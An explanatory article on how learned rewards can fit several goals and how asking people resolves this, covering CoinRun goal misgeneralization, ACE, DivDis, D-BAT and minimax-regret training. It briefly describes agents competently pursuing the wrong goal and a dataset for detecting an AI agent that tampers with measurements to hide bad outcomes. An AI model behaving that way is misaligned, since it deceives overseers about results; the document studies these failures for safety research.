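# Asking people which goal was meant when a learned reward can be extended in several ways

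## Why one set of examples can support several goals, and what a question adds

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from examples of what people want. They express the goal as a reward function, a rule that scores situations or behaviours by how well they serve the goal. A reward function for chess might give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives scores for them and gradually learns to favour those that score well, so the reward function largely determines what the agent ends up doing.

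It is easy to write a rule that rewards good chess. It is harder to write one for a household robot or a car in a busy city, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Hand-written rules also have loopholes. The survey mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Developers therefore often collect evidence of what people want, such as demonstrations, labels or choices between two behaviours, and fit a reward function to it, called a learned reward. This kind of training did much to make chat models useful, but the evidence usually fits more than one goal.

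### Happy people and videos of happy people

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Developers train an AI on videos of happy people, perhaps with videos of sad people as low-scoring examples. They hope it learns the goal "make people happy". But the goal "make videos of happy people" fits the same training data, and an AI powerful enough to pursue it would fill the universe with such videos. These two goals are candidate extrapolations, or candidates for short, which are reward functions that fit the training data about equally well but differ in new situations.

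Choosing the candidate that best fits the training data does not help here. Armstrong points out that the video goal fits perfectly, because the training data contain only videos. The intended goal fits less well because it depends on the lives of the people filmed, and someone can smile for the camera on a bad day. He thinks a system with a decent model of the world could still find the intended goal fairly easily, since human happiness explains the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. He has not proved this, and asking a person which goal was meant depends on it, because the person can only pick the right candidate if it is on the list.

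Candidate goals often diverge because the world has changed, not because the data was careless. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Modern surgery separated them, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. A learned reward has the same weakness when two features always occur together in training, as in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

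More data of the same kind may never show which goal was meant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what various kinds of evidence can reveal about a reward function when the supply is unlimited. If two reward functions lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations by that expert can distinguish them. This ambiguity is often harmless. For example, doubling every score changes the reward function but not the best behaviour, so nobody needs to ask which version is right. The ambiguity matters only when the candidates lead to different results in their intended use.

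When several goals fit the same examples, training can go wrong even if the data contains no errors. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals make the same behaviours optimal in every training situation. They prove that a training method that does not favour some agents over others when all do well in training may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal afterwards. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, which are always right. It could learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

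The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how often. Real training methods tend towards whatever feature is simplest or most conspicuous, but that may not be the intended one, since sand is easier to detect than a camel. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained sets of 25 reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. The models in each set were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting conditions. On familiar data their accuracy was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when used to pick the best of 16 new answers, two models whose initial training on general text had started from different random seeds picked different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. The reward models were small by current standards, but the disagreement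 persisted as they grew from 220 million parameters to 3 billion.

### Generating candidates, then choosing among them

An obvious response is to find the candidates first and then choose among them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They first train several models that all fit the labelled examples but make different predictions on new, unlabelled ones, then use a little extra information to choose among them. In their main example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One model could sort the pictures by animal and another by background, and both would classify every training picture correctly. Standard training would return only one of these models, with no sign that the other existed. The label for a single picture of a cow in the desert is enough to decide between them.

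The method needs a diverse ensemble, a set of models deliberately trained to fit the same data while differing from one another on new cases. Lee and colleagues note that ordinary copies of a model, trained separately, all tend towards the same simple explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every reward model in one of their groups gave a high score to the same long-winded reply that failed to address the request. When all the candidates share a mistake, they do not disagree, so nothing prompts a question.

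The examples can also support too many candidates. In the interview Armstrong describes pictures with one digit above another, always a zero on a zero or a one on a one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could equally use the upper left curve of the top zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments, and each gives a different candidate. His solution is to use new, unlabelled pictures to narrow the candidates. Pictures of a zero on a one would make the choice between top and bottom matter, but nobody has to choose between the left and right halves of a digit if no picture ever separates them.

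Another thousand pictures of cows on grass would not rule out either of the cow-and-camel models, because the two agree on every one of them. A query, a question put to a person or a substitute, can help by covering a case that the original examples did not. Researchers call whatever supplies the answer an oracle. In experiments the oracle is often a computer program rather than a person, which matters when judging how well a method would work with real people.

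### Three ways to choose the question

People's time is limited, so the agent has to be selective. One approach is to ask about cases in the disagreement region, where at least two remaining candidates give different verdicts. The candidates disagree about the cow in the desert, for example, but not about a cow in a meadow. Even a perfectly reliable answer about a case outside the region rules out no candidates.

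Candidates can also disagree about situations that never come up, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn against asking about situations that the agent's current behaviour would never bring about. So another approach is to ask questions whose answers would change what the agent should do. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a robot-learning method that chooses questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the robot's performance. The method beat its competitors with fewer questions in a grid world, a driving simulation and a pushing task with a real robot. The common alternative, expected information gain, measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the candidates, whether or not that uncertainty affects any decision.

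The agent can also ask which candidate in a small, diverse set is right, rather than asking about a single case. For example, software trained to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays can learn to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Given one model that relies on the lung and another that relies on the drain, a developer could look at which part of the image each model uses and choose between them. Lee and colleagues suggest this kind of inspection as a way to choose without new labels, but it requires a set small enough to look through and candidates that a person can understand.

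It is unclear how much choosing questions carefully helps in general. Kaufmann and colleagues review some experiments in which randomly chosen questions did about as well, and they consider it an open problem which selection rule suits which task.

### Answers from people who make mistakes

So far the answers have been correct. Real people slip, and they slip more when the options are close. The usual way to describe this is the noisy-choice model, which researchers also call the Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that a person's true goal assigns to options A and B, the probability that the person prefers A to B is

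1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp is the exponential function. If A is better by 2, the person picks A about 88% of the time. If A is better by only 0.2, the figure is about 55%, little better than a coin toss.

These percentages also determine how strong the evidence from an answer is. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, and one puts A ahead by 2 while the other puts B ahead by 2. If the person picks A, the probability of the candidate favouring A rises from 50% to 88%. With gaps of 0.2, it rises only to 55%. A majority vote among roughly 140 independent answers to this closer question would be right as often as one answer to the easier question. This is a problem for an agent that simply asks whatever it finds hardest to predict. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that one popular selection rule favours questions on which the person's own answer is close to random, and another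 query of that kind teaches the agent very little.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result. Two reward models can therefore give the same answer quite different scores and still rank every pair of answers the same way. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings on identical data and got widely varying scores for the same correct answer about who created Superman. This variation may reflect different learned goals, but the different choices that Eisenstein and colleagues observed are stronger evidence of that.

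The noisy-choice model is also used outside chat models. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a version of it to people who teach robots. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank students' work from judgements of which of two pieces is better. In that paper's simulations with moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with random choices barely worsened the ranking.

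Collecting more answers helps average out random errors, but not all errors are random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic example of Linda, a fictional woman whom psychologists described to people as outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most people then judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true. Asking more people would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Many versions of the formula multiply the reward gap by a number that stands for the person's reliability. Horter and colleagues lower that number for answers that look biased, which gives those answers less weight but does not reveal the correct ones.

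### Asking, gambling and compromising

A question is not the only way to deal with two candidates. The agent can bet on one of them, or look for an action that both score fairly well. Suppose only two candidates remain, R1 and R2, and they are equally likely. The agent can take one of three actions, with these scores:

| Action | Score if R1 is right | Score if R2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
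| B | 0 | 10 |
| C (compromise) | 7 | 7 |

Whether the agent should ask before acting depends on the numbers in the table and on factors the table leaves out. Four questions apply to any method that determines the goal by asking people.

- What does asking cost? People's attention is the main expense, and the number of possible questions grows quickly. Comparing every pair among 100 essays would take 4,950 judgements, which is why Jayasinghe and colleagues select pairs at all.
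- How good are the answers? Random slips call for more answers, while a shared bias calls for a different question or a different person.
- What happens while the agent waits? During training an agent can usually carry on learning in the meantime. An agent at work needs a default action, which might be to stop, to continue or to do only what it can later reverse.
- Does the question have an answer that someone can give? Armstrong notes that the everyday idea of temperature has two modern descendants, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth, and it is hard to say that either is the true one. In the code example of Friedl and colleagues there is a right answer, but the engineer cannot see the bug.

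## A game agent that must learn whether it wants the coin or the wall

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a gold coin. A program generates new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. In the standard version, the character starts at the left end of the level and the coin is at the right end, next to a wall. Only the coin earns a reward, but since it is always at the right end, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the right end" both fit the rewards the agent receives.

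Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function was correct throughout, since it gave reward only for the coin.

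An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, which can make it look better than it is. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it evidently wasn't using the coin to decide where to go.

A third candidate goal was moving right. The agents in the original experiment had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts how much reward is coming. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to its predictions. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. An agent trying to reach the wall would have stopped there, but the agent kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor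 had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

Small changes to the training levels can prevent this particular failure. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels helped greatly, and Shah and colleagues got good results by varying its position within the last fifth of the level. But developers have to know in advance that the coin's position matters, and they need a correct reward on the changed levels.

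### One answer, after 50 levels of exploration

Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, developed a method that needs no reward on the new levels. It is called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, and it has the same two stages as the cow-and-camel method of Lee and colleagues. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe the experiment as follows:

1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end and the usual reward.
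2. It explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward on these levels.
3. ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, and produced two reward functions. One gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each reward function and picked the right one.
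5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using the chosen reward function to score itself.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two reward functions without asking which one was meant. For comparison, they included a standard agent and a baseline that chose at random among moves to the right. All four then played levels with the coin in random places.

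| Agent | Share of levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person's answer | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat random moves to the right by less than four percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues think it did so only by avoiding monsters and lava. The full ACE agent beat the standard one by 12.57 points. The prudent agent achieved half of that gain without any answer about which goal was meant, so including the second candidate goal helped about as much as learning which one was right. Compromise probably works unusually well in CoinRun, because the coin tends to lie on the way to the right-hand wall. It would do worse in a game where every step towards one goal took the agent further from the other.

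The agents' behaviour on individual levels is consistent with the numbers. On one level, both agents jump over the coin, but the ACE agent turns back for it while the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely. On another, the coin lies just in front of some monsters. The ACE agent goes straight for the coin, while the standard agent, which would have to get past the monsters to reach the wall, stays on the left.

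The tests covered 50,000 levels, so luck in the choice of levels can't explain gaps this large, though luck in training might explain some of them. The researchers give a single rate for each agent and don't report how much it varied over repeated training runs. They also don't report a control that practised on the new levels with the wrong reward function, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice alone. The best agent still missed the coin on 28% of levels, and the researchers don't say how often it died and how often it went past the coin.

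Choosing between two equally likely candidates takes one bit of information, so the person in this experiment had to provide about as little as a query can require. But CoinRun has vastly more than two possible reward functions. ACE used up to 2,500 unlabelled images to narrow these down to a pair that a person could easily tell apart. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrives at two sensible candidates instead of hundreds of useless ones. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that a patent was pending. Armstrong told him that the agent made good progress with half as many examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none. Kahn describes ACE as testing the two hypotheses against the new data by itself, but in the published experiment a person made the choice, and Armstrong and colleagues leave automatic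 selection to later work.

The agent also acted on 50 levels before it learned which goal was intended. This exploration is harmless in CoinRun, but a delivery robot could do damage in that time.

### An agent that asked for help too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried the simpler approach of letting the agent ask for help as it played. They trained one agent on the standard levels and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move. The first agent didn't learn from these answers, so each one helped for a single time step.

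The agent asked whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. For example, the researchers could have it ask whenever the probability of its most probable move fell within the lowest 20% of values recorded during training. In practice, it then asked on about 20% of time steps. They tried five uncertainty measures, all based on the scores the agent gave its possible moves, and ran every experiment on 1,000 levels. Because the price of a supervisor's time varies too much to assign it a single figure, they compared methods that asked equally often.

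All five measures beat playing without help, and none was significantly better than the others. However, the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall, when the level should have ended and had not, and by then it had usually made its mistake. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was what had changed.

The researchers then tried a detector that learns what familiar observations look like and flags any that are far from them. When it used the screen image, it barely improved on the five uncertainty measures, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when it used the agent's internal state, meaning the numbers that the agent's network computes just before choosing a move. But even then it only roughly matched an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random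 asking also clearly beat the five uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it works because it spreads the requests over the whole level, so some of them come early enough to matter.

They trained two policies, called skylines, to see how much room for improvement was left. At each step, a skyline chooses between the agent's move and the expert's. It learns to choose by training on the test levels, which a real agent could not do. One skyline received the screen image and the other received only the agent's internal state. Both did far better than asking at random, and even better than the expert playing alone.

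The two skylines used the expert very differently, though. The one that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the internal state asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so asking there was a good way to get help near a coin without being able to tell where it was.

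Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. In training the agent could earn full reward by heading right, so it didn't need to track the coin separately. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that the coin made no difference to the critic, but the evidence is indirect. The internal state may have held a faint trace of the coin that the second skyline didn't use because ledges worked well enough. A more direct test, which the researchers don't report, would be to train a small classifier to tell from the internal state alone whether a coin is on the screen.

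If they are right, no choice of threshold would have fixed the problem. An agent whose only candidate is "go right" has nothing to be unsure about when a coin appears in the middle of a level, so the disagreement region is empty. The question in the ACE experiment, which used the same game, was useful because the coin was already one of the two options. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues more generally that, for AI systems that act unprompted, measures of uncertainty assume that the system's description of its task already includes everything it might not know. Random questions don't rely on that assumption, which is a good reason to keep a few in any scheme for choosing queries.

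### When to hand over control

Some of the same researchers then checked whether CoinRun was a special case. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. This time, each step under the expert's control reduced the agent's score by a fraction of the average reward per step, and the researchers varied that fraction from 0 to 1. At 1, an agent that left everything to the expert would score about zero.

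No method performed best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random asking, with its frequency tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Among policies trained directly on the test environments, as the skylines were, those that could see the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 than those that relied only on the agent's internal state or its move probabilities. The CoinRun diagnosis therefore seems to hold more widely, and an agent that has only learned to do a task alone may carry little usable information about when it needs help. The experts were all programs, and a human supervisor would be less consistent.

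Internal signals can work better in other systems. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its alarm monitors the signals that pass from the part of the model that interprets images and words to the part that produces movements. If these signals stray too far from the patterns in successful demonstrations, the robot calls an expert, who finishes the task. The alarm detected failures better than the others tested in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. One possible reason, which the paper did not test, is that such models learn from a wide range of images and text, and so represent many things that the task never rewarded. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the robots had the right goal but lacked the skill to reach it in an unfamiliar layout.

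Their experiment on timing is relevant to both problems. The robot had to open a drawer and move an object that lay at an unfamiliar angle, and the researchers fixed when the expert took over. After retraining on equal amounts of the expert's actions, the robot succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over at once and 78% if the expert had waited until step 80. An expert who steps in immediately spends much of the demonstration on things the robot can already do, while one who steps in too late must first undo the robot's mistakes. The method therefore has the robot ask sooner next time if the expert's first movements reverse its own, and wait longer if it would have done the same as the expert.

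### Training on the levels where the goals differ

Another option is to look for revealing situations during training, so that the agent has less to ask about later. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with a measure called regret:

regret on a level = best possible expected score − the agent's expected score

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary keeps picking the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep its regret low even on those.

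Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the coin is away from the wall in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.001 on average, so ordinary training could easily stop there. The adversary would keep picking the rare levels, where the agent's regret could be as high as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the share of revealing levels is no larger than the error that training tolerates. They also prove that an agent within the same tolerance of the minimax-regret optimum will be within that tolerance of the best possible score after deployment, provided the adversary could have chosen the levels the agent meets there.

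Real adversaries fall short of this ideal. The researchers tested three maze games, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were revealing. In the cheese game, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the levels were revealing. The strongest method succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game, because high scores on that game's revealing levels were so rare that the estimate was too low.

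The method does not need anyone to name the wrong goal in advance, which is an advantage over moving the coin by hand. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on the levels where the goals differ, and they acknowledge that in practice a reward function may be wrong in such corner cases. In a maze or in CoinRun, the reward is reliable because the programmers wrote down what counts as success. When nobody has written down the intended goal, the adversary can still find a level on which two candidate goals differ, but a person has to say which of them is right.

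## Image classifiers with two explanations for the same labels

When every cow in the training pictures is on grass and every camel is on sand, a classifier can use either the animal or the background to predict the label, much as the CoinRun agent could go for the coin or the wall. Lee and colleagues' method for such data is called DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate). It uses unlabelled pictures, which must come from the setting where the classifier will be used and must include some cows on sand or camels on grass.

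A classifier that distinguishes success from failure can be used as a reward function, as in the ACE experiment. Choosing whether a classifier should label images by the animal or the background is therefore a simple case of choosing between goals.

### Training heads to be independent

DivDis trains a single neural network with several outputs, called heads. The heads share the layers that turn an image into features, and each has its own final layer that turns those features into a prediction. Training minimises a total with three parts:

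loss = error on labelled pictures + λ1 × dependence between heads + λ2 × skew in each head's predictions

The developer sets the weights λ1 and λ2. The first part makes every head fit the labels. The second uses the unlabelled pictures and measures the mutual information between each pair of heads, which is how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

sum over a and b of p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

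Here p(a, b) is the share of pictures on which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. The result is zero when the predictions are statistically independent.

The table shows the problem with making the heads contradict each other on every unlabelled picture. It uses a set with equal numbers of four kinds of picture.

| Unlabelled picture | Animal head | Background head | Opposite of the animal head |
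|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | cow |

The last head always disagrees with the animal head, but it uses exactly the same feature and has learned nothing about backgrounds. It also mislabels cows on grass, which contradicts the training labels. Its mutual information with the animal head is 1 bit, the same as if the two always agreed. The animal and background heads agree on half of the pictures, and neither head's prediction helps in guessing the other's, so their mutual information is zero.

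A head that called every new picture a camel would also be independent of the others, because its prediction would never vary. The third part of the loss discourages this by comparing the mix of labels each head predicts on the new pictures with an expected mix, usually the one in the training data.

### Picking a head

Once the heads are trained, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by total disagreement, which is the sum of the differences between the predictions of every pair of heads. A person labels the few pictures at the top of the ranking, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels.

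Labelling random pictures is less efficient, because many will show cows on grass, on which the heads agree. But people can do the labelling before anyone has trained the heads. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. One label was enough to find the better head when they chose the image by how much the heads disagreed, while random labelling worked with 32 labels.

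A third approach needs no new labels. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. On a training image of a digit and a vehicle, both heads predicted the same label, but one head's heat map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the task is about vehicles can choose a head by looking at the heat maps for that one image.

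A heat map works well when the competing features are in different places. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) used digits whose colour and shape both predicted the label. A heat map would probably highlight the digit whichever feature a model used, so a person would need to see how each model labels a digit in an unusual colour.

### How many labels the choice takes

Lee and colleagues also prove how many randomly chosen labels are enough to find the best head. Suppose there are N heads, the best has an error rate lower than the second best by Δ, and the developer accepts a probability δ of picking the wrong one. The number of labels is

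m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random samples is likely to be from the true value. The probability that a head's measured error rate is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 × exp(−mΔ²/2). If no head is off by that much, the best head also has the lowest measured error rate. Summing this probability over all N heads and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

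For two heads with error rates of 10% and 40%, and a 5% chance of a wrong choice, m = 2 × (1.386 + 2.996) / 0.09, or 98 labels after rounding up. Doubling the number of heads raises this only to 113, but with two heads, shrinking the gap between error rates from 30 percentage points to 10 raises it to 877.

The experiments needed far fewer labels than the formula gives, partly because the formula covers the worst case and partly because it assumes that the pictures to label are chosen at random. Suppose the two heads disagree on 40% of the pictures, and the better head is right on seven-eighths of those. Its accuracy is then 30 percentage points higher across all the pictures and 75 points higher on those where the heads disagree. If the pictures to label are drawn at random from this disagreement region, the formula gives 16 labels. By exact calculation, choosing the head that matches most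 of just three labels would pick the better one 96% of the time. DivDis instead labels the pictures with the most disagreement, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

These figures also assume that the labels are correct. If the person mislabels a random 20% of the pictures in the disagreement region, the gap there falls from 75 points to 45, and the formula gives 44 labels. Mistakes that depend on the background are worse, because someone who glances at a small picture of a sandy scene and types "camel" supplies evidence for the wrong head. Lee and colleagues didn't test the effect of labeling mistakes, since they took the answers from the data sets' own labels.

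### Results on birds, faces and tumours

The main test used Waterbirds, a set of images that researchers made by pasting waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water and land. In the original training set, 240 of the 4,795 images break the usual pairing of bird and background. Lee and colleagues removed these so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest, called worst-group accuracy.

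DivDis scored 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained models scored 34.8%, which is worse than guessing, because models that rely on the background are systematically wrong about a waterbird on land. Applying the selection step to the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, because both of its models had learned much the same thing.

A smaller experiment shows the same lack of diversity more directly. Each data point had three features, any one of which could predict the label. Separately trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three, while the DivDis heads spread out towards rules based on single features.

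With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two other methods did with 128. One added the extra labelled pictures to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of a finished network. DivDis had the advantage of also using unlabelled pictures, so this doesn't show that it generally needs 32 times fewer labels. But unlabelled pictures are usually easier to get than people's answers.

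The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. On the ordinary version, where the training data include some exceptions to this correlation, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. JTT, a competing method, reached 81.1%, but it needed validation images annotated by both hair colour and gender to tune its settings. When the researchers tuned on average accuracy alone, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

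Lee and colleagues also made four versions of CelebA, each pairing two different attributes without exception in the training data. DivDis did best on three of them. On the fourth, where the task was to recognise wavy hair and the misleading feature was high cheekbones, it scored 67.1%, against 71.9% for ordinary training. Ordinary training probably already tended towards the right feature there, and in that case forcing the heads to differ in their predictions can do harm.

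A more realistic test used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on a hospital absent from the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. This is good evidence that the method works at scale, with about 600,000 unlabelled images, but weaker evidence about choosing between explanations, because nobody had identified the competing explanations.

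The gain was small on the chest X-rays. For patients without a drain, the probability that the classifier ranked a diseased lung above a healthy one rose from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had also balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which a developer could do only if they already knew about the problem.

### What the unlabelled pictures must contain

Pagliardini and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains one model in the ordinary way, then a separate model that must fit the same labels while giving different answers from the first on as many unlabelled pictures as possible. On the coloured digits, with colours reassigned at random for the test, ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy and D-BAT reached 90.2%.

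D-BAT's accuracy depends heavily on which unlabelled images it receives. On the images of digits and vehicles, where chance is 50%, it reached 73.3%, but only 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed animals and other objects in place of cars and trucks. On Camelyon17 it scored 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from a different one. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a bad choice of unlabelled images can create a new shortcut. If they came from a different camera, for example, the second model could detect the camera and reverse its predictions whenever it did, without learning anything new about animals.

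The two methods also work best with different amounts of conflict between the features. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the share of unlabelled pictures on which the intended and misleading features pointed to different labels. DivDis was most accurate when the features conflicted on half of the pictures, and D-BAT when they conflicted on all of them. Away from these values, accuracy dropped by as much as 30 percentage points.

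The cow-and-camel table shows why. If half the unlabelled pictures are ordinary cows on grass and camels on sand, D-BAT pushes its second model to misclassify that half. If every unlabelled picture is a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the true animal and background rules always disagree, and DivDis pushes its heads away from that pair of rules. The effect was much smaller on the celebrity photographs, where a version of DivDis scored 86.1% at its best share of conflicting pictures and 84.8% when the features always conflicted. Still, a developer can't easily measure that share without labelling the pictures first.

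A later version of ACE, described in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), tries to relax this requirement. The developer states a minimum share of conflicting pictures, and training pushes the heads apart only on the pictures where they already disagree most. Across six data sets, ACE with a minimum of 50% beat both older methods whenever the true share was at least 50%, but did poorly when it was lower. With a minimum of 10%, it did best when the true share was 10% and worse as the share rose. So the developer still has to know something about the new setting, though a rough lower limit is easier to supply than an exact figure.

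Daniels and colleagues also describe a task where nobody has to label examples to choose between the heads. The task is to recognise when an AI agent has tampered with measurements to hide a bad outcome. One candidate rule is that the outcome is good, and the other is that the measurements look good. In these data the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so when the two heads disagree, the one that predicts a bad outcome must be right. ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised detector on one of the two data sets and fell short of it on the other.

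*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train diverse models without a separate unlabelled set. But if both rules give the same label for every available picture, someone still has to find a picture where they differ before a label can decide between them.

### When no head has learned the right rule

Lee and colleagues also ran a harder test with images made of four smaller pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the rule based on handwritten digits. For the rule based on photographs of objects, the hardest of the four, it was 53.4%, barely better than chance and well below the estimated ceiling of 68.7%. If the developer had meant the photograph rule, no amount of labelling would have fixed this low accuracy.

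Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone doesn't guarantee an accurate head. For a suitable set of n unlabelled pictures with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 heads, any two of which agree on at most half of the pictures, and none of which is right on more than half. With four pictures, for instance, there can be seven such heads. DivDis succeeds with two heads because neural networks tend to learn certain features rather than arbitrary rules, and the method works if the intended feature is among them.

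Earlier training strongly affects which features those are. In one experiment on Waterbirds, DivDis scored 81.3% with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 28.9% with the same kind of network trained from scratch. Benoit and colleagues always used the true labels to pick the best head, so the low score came from the heads themselves, not from choosing the wrong one.

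The type of network matters too. In the main comparison on Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis scored 70.5% with ResNet50 and 22.7% with ViT-B/16, two standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet. On a set of pictures of household and office objects, ViT-B/16 did better, with 70.7% against 55.9%. A developer with a new task would have to try several networks, and comparing them properly takes labelled pictures from the new setting, which DivDis is supposed to reduce the need for.

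Adding heads didn't solve the problem. With another pretrained network, the best head scored 49.4% when there were two heads and 48.4% when there were five, and performance fell further with as many as 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the training procedure, which averages the disagreement over all pairs, doesn't work well with so many heads.

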